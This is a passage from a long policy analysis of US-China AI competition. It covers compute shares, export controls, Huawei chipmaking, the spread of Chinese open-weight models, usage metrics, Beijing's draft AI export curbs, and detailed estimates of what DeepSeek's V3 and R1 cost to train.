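Part of the gap between 8% and 15% arises because Epoch AI's figure leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Dean counted chips in Malaysia and Singapore that he thought they were using. Still, China seems to have had less compute to pool than the group expected. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and was gaining share, in line with Dean's forecast.

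If China put two-thirds of that 8% into one project, as the group assumed it would with the 15%, an American leader with 15–20% would have three to four times as much compute as that project. The table's method then gives a lag of eight to ten months at 5x growth. The compute view, applied consistently, now implies a longer lag than the one the group forecast in 2025.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, also forecast in July 2025 that the capability gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls had more effect. The second condition wasn't met, because the US government loosened the controls.

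RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a reason why strong Chinese models kept appearing despite export controls, which is that the controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company with few chips can still concentrate them on one good model, but it will struggle to run many experiments or serve many customers. Moonshot's decision to stop taking subscriptions after K3's launch fits this account. But if strong models don't count against the view that computing power decides who leads, critics need another way to test it, such as how many customers Chinese companies can serve or how many large training runs they can complete each year.

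### Whether scarcity makes developers efficient

Critics of the controls instead took R1 as evidence that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become efficient, so the controls had strengthened the company they were supposed to hold back.

Much of the Chinese AI industry is short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It describes efficiency as the main way for such companies to compete, and DeepSeek as the best-known example. In written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan listed limited access to compute and capital among the reasons China's industry focuses on efficient models and on applying AI.

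Amodei rejected the argument that a shortage of chips explained DeepSeek's methods, and thought the better explanation was that its engineers were very good. The company reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and he guessed that the main American developers had only two to three times as many. His reply depends on the report of 50,000 chips, which he admitted might be wrong.

A reader of *Why America Wins* argued that DeepSeek had already reported similar efficiency for V2 in June 2024, and that American companies hadn't bothered to compete on efficiency because they didn't need to. Dean replied that outsiders don't know what closed models cost to train and that Google might have trained some of its smaller ones for less than $6 million. He accepted that DeepSeek might have led for a while among models of its size, but not by more than six months.

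Nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have developed without export controls, so neither side can prove its case. But Liang's fourfold estimate suggests that by mid-2024 scarcity hadn't made Chinese developers more efficient than foreign ones overall. Efficient methods also spread, so for scarcity to close the gap, Chinese developers would have to keep finding new methods faster than the leaders could copy them.

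*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes how Chinese companies have adapted, for instance by processing many requests together. But it adds that even DeepSeek, which had become the symbol of such adaptation, still answered most requests on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

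A related worry is that American restrictions push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips, funding the industry that will eventually make the restrictions useless. This has partly happened. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper, after the United States restricted the H20. In August that year, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chips had largely overcome the American curbs.

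The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI traces the shortfall to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, those figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically, it would still reach only about 11%.

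Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of Huawei's largest projects, a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

One forum critic complained that Dean's forecast practically ignored Chinese production, pointing to CloudMatrix, a Huawei system that links hundreds of the company's chips. In the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, someone replied that the forecast had counted Chinese chips, that CloudMatrix cost about twice as much for the same compute, and that American companies were spending four to five times as much money. The same person still gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States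 in compute after 2030.

Selling China better chips would keep customers away from Huawei, but it would also give China more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling it three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Policymakers are choosing between limiting China's computing power now and slowing its chip industry later, and the right choice depends on when compute will matter most.

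*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes China as betting on the long run. In its account, China accepts that it will trail in compute, and therefore in models, for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to win on applications in the meantime. The essay is not a Chinese government document, so the real policy may be less tidy. Still, Chinese chip production can be treated as a minor factor in a scenario that ends in 2028, but not in one that runs to 2035.

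### Amodei's interest in the argument

The commercial interest behind Anthropic's 2028 paper also applies to Amodei's essay. A reader commenting on Gary Marcus's newsletter quoted the complaint that Amodei was urging controls "that would help his company". Amodei also had reason to reassure investors that DeepSeek hadn't undermined Anthropic's business, and the essay roughly does that.

Amodei had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks before R1 came out, so he didn't adopt that position in response to it. Others also support the general claim about compute. Lin, who works for a Chinese competitor, described a larger gap than Amodei did, although a Chinese developer may have its own reasons to emphasize its chip shortage. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell models and says it would be happiest if the United States and China stopped racing.

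DeepSeek's place on the cost curve is harder for readers to check, because the 4x rate is Amodei's guess, the 2x penalty for V3 is his judgement, and only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost to train.

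## The view that the source of open models matters more than the size of the lead

Even if computing power decides who builds the best model, most people may use a different one. A company that wants to sort customer emails or check parts on a production line rarely needs the best model. If a free model from a developer several months behind can do the work, the company has little reason to pay for a better one. On this view, influence goes to whoever supplies the models that others build on, and the size of the lead matters much less.

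JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), describes the American and Chinese strategies as "different theories of how AI competition is won". The United States expects the most capable models to bring a lasting advantage, while China expects more from wide adoption of models that are "good enough". The bank cites R1 as a reason to look beyond chips and test scores, because it thinks the release revealed a much narrower gap than people expected and exposed the limits of the usual analysis. Few documents cite DeepSeek so directly as the reason for changing a framework, although the bank adds that R1 revealed the state of the competition and did not alter it. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), a CSIS analysis, suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

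The idea predates the Chinese successes of 2026. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), a threat-intelligence report, judged that diffusion (the spread of a technology through an economy) will very likely decide which country benefits from AI. Others had compared R1 to Sputnik, but Recorded Future preferred the "missile gap" of the same period, because countries then competed on how much they could build and not just on who invented something first. American leaders also relied for years on bad figures about Soviet missiles, and Recorded Future similarly couldn't tell which country was ahead on diffusion. Although it stressed diffusion and found China ahead on patents in many industries, it still expected the United States to keep its overall lead until 2030.

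### How free models are supposed to bring influence

Luong (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Two Loops*, a working paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong describes two self-reinforcing cycles.

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, other people download and fine-tune the model and upload their versions. Rival developers can start from these versions instead of paying to train a model from scratch, and their own releases attract more users. In late 2025, for example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, was a small video-captioning model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

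The other cycle takes place in factories and warehouses. Cheap models let manufacturers use AI in more of their operations, and those operations produce data that nobody can collect from the internet. Developers use the data to improve their models, and manufacturers then find more uses for the models.

Luong thinks small, specialised models connect these cycles. A camera that inspects parts can use a model with a few billion parameters, and Nvidia researchers whom Luong cites estimate that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as the largest ones. American chip controls target large training runs, so they do little to slow this kind of progress. If Luong is right, a scenario can assume that China has a small share of the world's compute and that Chinese models still do much of the world's ordinary AI work.

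The argument is weakest on how data gets back to the developer. A factory that runs Qwen on its own machines sends Alibaba no data unless it chooses to. Luong acknowledges that China's data security law restricts sharing, and quotes a co-founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) who called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered". The one factory the paper uses as an example, in Guangdong, saved a little over $140,000 a year, which is useful but little evidence of a national advantage.

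Qian objects more broadly in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people still affected by the DeepSeek shock lump open-weight use together with talent, electricity and data, and take all of it as proof that China is catching up. Developers now gain more from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, and raw records don't easily become the specialised data it requires. Qian adds that Chinese developers still buy some of that data from outside. This is a good reply to the claim that wide use will produce better models, but it doesn't address the simpler claim that a supplier gains influence from the use itself.

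### Who supplies open models

Before R1, discussion of open models centred on Meta. An article in Just Security, apparently from before the release, treats Meta's Llama as the leading case and names Mistral (France) and Falcon (United Arab Emirates) as other well-known suppliers. Americans worried mostly about model weights reaching China. In November 2024, CNAS (2024) noted that closed developers were spending vast sums to prevent their weights from being stolen or exported.

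China already published many open models at that point. In Luong's count, based on Epoch AI's database, the cumulative number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The Chinese government had encouraged open-source AI platforms since 2017, years before R1, and local governments had put money into them. Luong observes that after R1, Beijing began to promote China abroad as the world's provider of open AI.

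After R1, the makers of the best open models changed. By October 2025, models from Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the food-delivery company Meituan had all displaced Meta's on the ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena. In December, DeepSeek released the first open model to reach gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but by the following summer it had fallen behind its Chinese rivals. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July with 57, three points below the best closed American model, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. In September 2026, Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* gave four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, as examples of the most capable open-weight models.

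A scenario that used "DeepSeek" to stand for Chinese open AI was already out of date. At least four Chinese companies could supply a strong model, and the lead among them changed within months. The supply of Chinese open models is therefore harder to interrupt by accident, because it doesn't depend on any single company's finances or plans.

### What downloads and usage measure

Chinese state media have published many of the recent figures, which they attribute to Hugging Face and Alibaba. Some appear in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) and Zhang's Global Times article *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026). American sources also show Chinese models ahead in downloads. The ATOM project, an American group that campaigns for open models, found that Chinese models passed American ones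 in total downloads in August 2025. A month later Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which reports findings from Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

| What people count | Figure | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, by country | Chinese models 41% over the year to July 2026, the largest share (Xinhua) | Who uses the files, and how often |
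| Hugging Face downloads, by developer | Qwen 3 billion, Google 418 million, Meta 227 million in six months to August 2026 (Zhang) | The same |
| Models that others derived from Qwen | Over 100,000 at the end of 2025 (Luong); over 300,000 by August 2026, by Alibaba's count (Zhang) | Versions that companies keep private |
| Tokens that customers send through OpenRouter | Chinese models close to 60% in August 2026 (Rogin and Frankel) | Direct sales by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
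| Visits to chatbot and similar sites | American models 93% in August 2025, a RAND figure (Luong) | Models inside other companies' products |
| Share of the population using AI | United States 28.3%, China 16.3% in late 2025, a Microsoft figure with weaker data for China (Luong) | Which country's models people use |

Downloads are the weakest of these measures. Three billion in six months is more than 16 million a day, far more than the number of people who could be choosing a model. Much of the total must come from automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly. But a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one to the total. The number of derived models is a little better, because someone had to work with the original to make each one, though it includes compressed copies and simple mergers of two models.

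Token counts come closer to measuring actual work, but OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around among models, so they probably care more about price than other buyers do. Rogin and Frankel report that the Chinese share of tokens there had almost tripled since January. That share overstates the share of spending if Chinese models are cheaper. Luong compares two models that had the same score in January 2026, Kimi K2.5 at $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 at $4.81. If Chinese models generally cost a quarter as much as American ones, a 60% share of tokens would bring in about 27% of the spending. Some of that would go to the businesses that host the models, many of them American.

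Developers choose Chinese models to build on, but website traffic reflects the wider public, most of whom use finished American products. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025, while DeepSeek, the most popular Chinese chatbot, had 451 million. American sites also led in search, image generation, video generation and coding tools, although Chinese or Chinese-founded products led in AI agents.

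Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen in its customer service, and CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as another American user of Chinese models. Luong reports a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That can hardly be true of all start-ups, and it makes more sense as a guess about those that already use open models.

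Some governments have paid for models built on Chinese ones, perhaps without knowing it. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with some public funding. People who examined its configuration files found that it was based on DeepSeek-V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen, as is another model with Japanese government funding, from the company Abeja.

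### The American response

In August 2025, six months after Altman's remark about the wrong side of history, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Luong counts the release among the American responses to DeepSeek's success. It is the clearest example of an American developer changing course after R1, although competition from Qwen had also grown by then.

In a passage quoted by Rogin and Frankel, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business", which would give them "geostrategic value". The passage mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, so it is safer to say that the policy followed R1 than that R1 caused it. According to Luong, the plan also proposes national marketplaces for computing time, because the largest AI companies keep their chip clusters to themselves.

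Meta, unlike OpenAI, moved away from open models. It released two versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 but held back the most powerful, Behemoth. By the end of the year, press reports said its next flagship, codenamed Avocado, would be available only through an API. Luong attributes the change partly to concern within Meta that Chinese developers, particularly DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work. DeepSeek used Llama only for some of its small distilled models, not for R1 itself. If Luong is right about the motive, DeepSeek's success contributed to both companies' shifts.

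Meta still releases some open-weight models, including Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The Hindustan Times reported the release that month in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Hedlin links to Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough for a personal device, so it competes with the small Qwen models rather than Kimi K3. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people run their own models, released the open-weight Nemotron 3 in March 2026. These releases give developers American options for modest tasks, where Luong expects most use. At the top end, Hedlin's examples from September include no American model.

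Analysts disagree about what Washington should do next. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, RAND, 2026) recommends more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences and recalibrated export controls. After K3's release, the White House instead considered restricting the Chinese models by putting their developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes a letter of objection from more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia. They profit from selling computing power to people who run open models. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* reports that OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, signed the letter days later.

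American policy may have helped Chinese suppliers in another way. The Commerce Department banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and then reversed the decision. An article in Lawfare argues that this damaged trust among foreign customers. Customers with their own copy of a model's weights don't have to worry about losing access to them, and the article notes that the American defence contractor Palantir had advised its clients to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

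### Whether use turns into power or profit

The idea that open models bring influence relies on a comparison with telecommunications. In the 2000s, Chinese companies sold subsidised network equipment to poorer countries, and some buyers later found it hard to switch away. Another article in Lawfare gives the example of Ethiopia, which needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power over its own network. In this comparison, open weights are the cheap equipment that gets a supplier into a market.

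Weights are easier to replace than mobile phone masts, though. A developer who has fine-tuned Qwen can usually fine-tune another model instead and keep the training data, the tests and most of the surrounding software. Llama was the default choice in 2024, but Qwen overtook it by September 2025. Meta gained little lasting influence from Llama's lead, and users could leave Qwen just as quickly if a better model appeared.

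The comparison fits services better than weights. A government that runs Chinese models in Chinese-owned data centres maintained by Chinese engineers has a problem much closer to Ethiopia's. Rakuten, by contrast, holds its own copy of V3 and can keep using it whatever DeepSeek or Beijing decides, though it can't make either of them publish a successor.

Luong also lists subtler kinds of influence. Chinese models may censor topics to satisfy Chinese rules, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's open models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. If most developers start from Chinese models, those models' technical choices could also become standards for everyone else. These concerns are reasonable but so far mostly hypothetical. The paper documents wide use in detail but gives much less evidence that this use has changed what people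 do or believe.

Commercial returns are smaller and further away. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that openness brought Chinese companies adoption and recognition abroad "at the cost of revenue". Luong adds that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, and suggests that foreign businesses may prefer American models for political and security reasons even when Chinese ones are nearly as good and much cheaper. But hardly anyone measures which models business software uses, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that companies are avoiding Chinese models either.

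The lack of profit matters because someone has to pay for the next model. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and that China's main cloud providers spent under $40 billion, although Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, offers one explanation, which is that giving the models away is less generous than it looks if they cost far less to train than American ones. That holds only while replication stays cheap, so the argument about open models also depends on replication cost.

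The view that the source of open models matters more than the size of the lead still depends on how large the lead is. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* puts the Chinese models at "something like 90%" of American capability for a fraction of the price. The figure is loose, since nobody has defined what the percentage measures, but it helps explain why customers choose them. Sorting emails doesn't get any harder, so a model that is good enough for it now will stay good enough. New uses, such as agents that work for days without supervision, may need the best models for some time. A developer several months behind can therefore keep the market for established tasks but miss most of the market for new ones.

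### Chinese developers and their government

China's commitment to openness looked firm in the summer of 2026. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, on 3 August and promised to publish the weights the following week. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month.

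There were also signs that China might limit openness. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi's speech paired openness with a call to "ensure security and controllability", and that Chinese policy routinely demands both without settling how to balance them. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes the same speech's call for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, August 2026) describes an emerging compromise in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

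On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers core technology for models that use "important data" in training and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold, and Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. The draft exempts material already in the public domain and offers simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source technology. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that selling access through an API would not.

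That last distinction could matter a great deal to a developer deciding how to reach foreign customers, who would face fewer formalities by keeping the weights and selling an API, which is the American business model. The proposal was open for a month of comments, but ChinaTalk found that one part applied immediately. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, even when the transfer has already begun, so officials will know what developers are sending abroad before deciding what to license. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as notice that Beijing could stop these exports, but sees no sign that it means to do so now.

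Developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, only three months after promising to release those of Qwen3.8-Max. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba's open models are the most downloaded, and its decision fits the pattern Anthropic noted in May of Chinese companies keeping their best models private. But this is only one release, and Alibaba may have had commercial reasons as well as security ones. The proposed size limit also wouldn't catch Qwen's small models, which account for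 much of its popularity.

### What would end the Chinese supply

Beijing could end the supply of Chinese open models fastest, by refusing licences for open releases or by making the security review so slow that models are outdated when they come out. But Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help to offset China's shortage of compute and give domestic chipmakers models to design around, and Homeland Security Newswire adds that they let Chinese AI reach other countries without an export licence. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation to spread Chinese AI, and cutting off its members so soon afterwards would harm China diplomatically. Rationing is more likely, with developers publishing small and medium-sized models and selling access to the largest.

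Companies might make the same choice without being ordered to. Moonshot's licence for K3 is already stricter than DeepSeek's licence for R1. A developer that leads its rivals has more to sell and less need for free publicity, so success could make Chinese developers less open, as it might have at Meta.

Chinese developers could also fall too far behind for their models to attract the same interest. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, linked delays at Zhipu to tighter American rules on renting chips in Asia, and reported that American developers had made their models harder to distil. Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index's methods, so this 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with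 the three-point gap in July.

An American ban would probably do less than its supporters hope. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, days before R1 came out. Zhipu later produced what was for a time the best open-weight model in the world, and by October 2026 customers could get its models through Amazon's cloud service. A stricter rule could stop American companies from using Chinese models, but it wouldn't stop users in Japan, Singapore or other countries.

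If the flow of new models stopped, users could keep running the existing weights for tasks that don't change, and would look elsewhere for the rest. Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta have all published open models, though Hedlin's examples in September 2026 included no American open model of similar strength to Kimi K3. The loss would hurt less if one of those companies had published a comparable model before the flow stopped.

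## What it costs to match a capability that already exists

Published figures for the cost of R1 run from $294,000 to $1.6 billion. The smallest covers only the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the largest, which covers all the servers that DeepSeek uses. Both could be right because they cover different things. A scenario writer estimating what a company has to spend to match an existing capability needs a figure in between, which is the hardest to find because companies rarely publish what they spend on experiments.

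| What the figure covers | Amount | Who supplied it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek | V3 itself, pilot experiments, staff |
| Final training run of V3 | $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Earlier research, staff, the R1 stage |
| All research compute behind both models | Perhaps $26–61 million | Nobody; a guess from other companies' spending, explained below | Staff, data |
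| DeepSeek's chips or servers | About $1 billion or $1.6 billion | Amodei; Patel and colleagues | Staff; chips also serve other purposes |

### The final training runs of V3 and R1

DeepSeek calculated both of its own figures by multiplying the hours its chips ran by $2, its assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 chip-hours, so all 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million. That is just under eight weeks on 2,048 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer documents added 119,000 chip-hours and post-training added 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million.

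Outsiders can check whether the figure is reasonable for a model of this design without seeing DeepSeek's logs. Epoch AI multiplied V3's 37 billion active parameters by its 14.8 trillion training tokens and by six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 23% of what DeepSeek's chips could in theory have done in 55 days. Epoch AI thought this unspectacular and wondered why the run had cost so much rather than so little. The general formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's count, but the paper assumes a lower price per chip-hour and so estimates a cost of only $2.9 million.

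Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own report of how much text it used. As Amodei pointed out, anyone can verify the size of a published model, but not the number of tokens used to train it, so the checks make the figure plausible without proving it. OpenAI's numbers for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, also suggest that V3's cost was not extraordinary. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments considering training their own models, puts the larger version of gpt-oss at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or $4.2 million at DeepSeek's hourly rate.

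The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, in January 2025, gave no cost for the reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate. They argued that this stage, especially generating training examples for it, needed so much compute that publishing the amount would have revealed how many chips DeepSeek had. A later version of the paper included the missing figures.

| Stage | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
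|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

If these figures are accurate, DeepSeek needed a quarter of the V3 cluster for less than twelve days, and the examples that Patel and colleagues thought were expensive took $10,000 of computing. Amodei's guess in January that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed was closer to these figures.

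Epoch AI had also estimated the cost of this stage before DeepSeek published it, at about $1 million, more than three times too high. It had to guess the size of each training step from an older DeepSeek paper, which implied that R1-Zero wrote about two trillion tokens during training. The later version of the paper gives 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 21 billion tokens at Epoch AI's assumed average of 4,000 tokens an answer. That is a hundredth of the guess, but training R1-Zero cost only about five times less than estimated because the chips ran at something like 1% of their top speed, compared with 23% in the main V3 run. In reinforcement learning the model has to write its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle. A later lab that uses its chips more efficiently could pay less than DeepSeek did.

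MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. It reported that the training took three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours, and cost $0.53 million. DeepSeek's figures are also self-reported, but the two companies worked separately and their costs were within a factor of two of each other. Both spent far less on reasoning than a base model costs.

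The $294,000 excludes some of the work on R1. DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, and didn't include those runs. The figure also leaves out payments to annotators who rewrote and checked examples, and DeepSeek doesn't separately list the cost of the two models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost of fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples appears to be missing too, but it would be small. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and at V3's pre-training rate a single pass through them takes under 800 chip-hours, or about $1,600.

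The two stages add up to $5.87 million for everything that went directly into R1. That total depends on the price of a chip-hour, which DeepSeek assumed rather than paid. At $1.50 an hour the total would be $4.4 million, and at $3 it would be $8.8 million.

### What the billion-dollar figures measure

Amodei relied on press reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. He put their price at about $1 billion. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000, including perhaps 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated $1.6 billion for the servers and another $944 million for running them. Neither estimate comes from DeepSeek, and the two aren't independent, because Amodei took his breakdown of the chips from SemiAnalysis.

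DeepSeek shares the fleet with High-Flyer, and they use it for trading, research, training and serving customers. A model's cost should include only the share of the fleet's cost that it used. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million together pay for four years of service, each chip costs about $1.45 an hour. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours cost roughly $4 million. The $1.6 billion that the AI Futures Project mistook for the "real cost" of the V3 run is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's own figure.

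The larger figures do help in estimating how big a company has to be to attempt something like R1. Amodei used his to argue that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of the American developers. But a follower doesn't have to own a billion dollars' worth of chips, since MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies.

### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek was open about the V3 figure excluding earlier research and experiments. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen said that the company ran hundreds of experiments to learn what it needed for the final run, so a fair comparison with American development budgets has to include them. He also said the figure omitted post-training. It does omit R1's post-training, but it includes a small amount for V3. As an example of the excluded work, Patel and colleagues said that a whole team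 spent months of staff time and computing on the method V3 uses to compress its record of earlier text.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what those experiments cost, but figures from three other companies offer a guide. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses the research compute spending that MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had to disclose when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model took to train, converted these into dollars for a range of chip prices and speeds, and calculated the share of research compute spending that went to those training runs. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

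| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

All three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released, including small-scale tests, generating training data, and unreleased models. If DeepSeek divided its spending as they did, the $5.87 million for R1 implies total research compute spending of between $26 million (at MiniMax's share) and $61 million (at OpenAI's). This estimate is crude because each share covers a year's worth of models, and DeepSeek may have been unusually thrifty or experimental.

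Denain and Wu also asked whether followers save money by learning from the leaders, in which case they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. The shares are uncertain. About a third of MiniMax's revenue came from its Hailuo video models, and the main one could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's documents show only what it paid outside companies for computing, so its true share is probably smaller than 12.3%.

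Denain and Wu concluded that three companies weren't enough to settle the matter. Even with thirty, the share of research compute spending that falls outside final runs would be an awkward measure of what followers save. A company could avoid most of the leader's failures, spend the savings on testing its own ideas, and end up with the same share as the leader. The amounts are more informative. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI on research compute, and more than three-quarters of that still went to things other than final runs, so a follower that budgets only for the final run will run out of money long before it has a model.

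Epoch AI takes this continued spending on experiments as a sign that copying ideas has limits. A developer that learned the leader's whole method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. Epoch AI guesses that this kind of copying can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

None of these figures include staff pay. Patel and colleagues counted about 150 employees at DeepSeek in early 2025, and Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior researcher there at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even if nobody earned more than that, the payroll would be $15 million to $30 million a year, several times the cost of V3's final run. Patel and colleagues had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates, so the actual payroll may be much higher.

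### Replications that began with someone else's model

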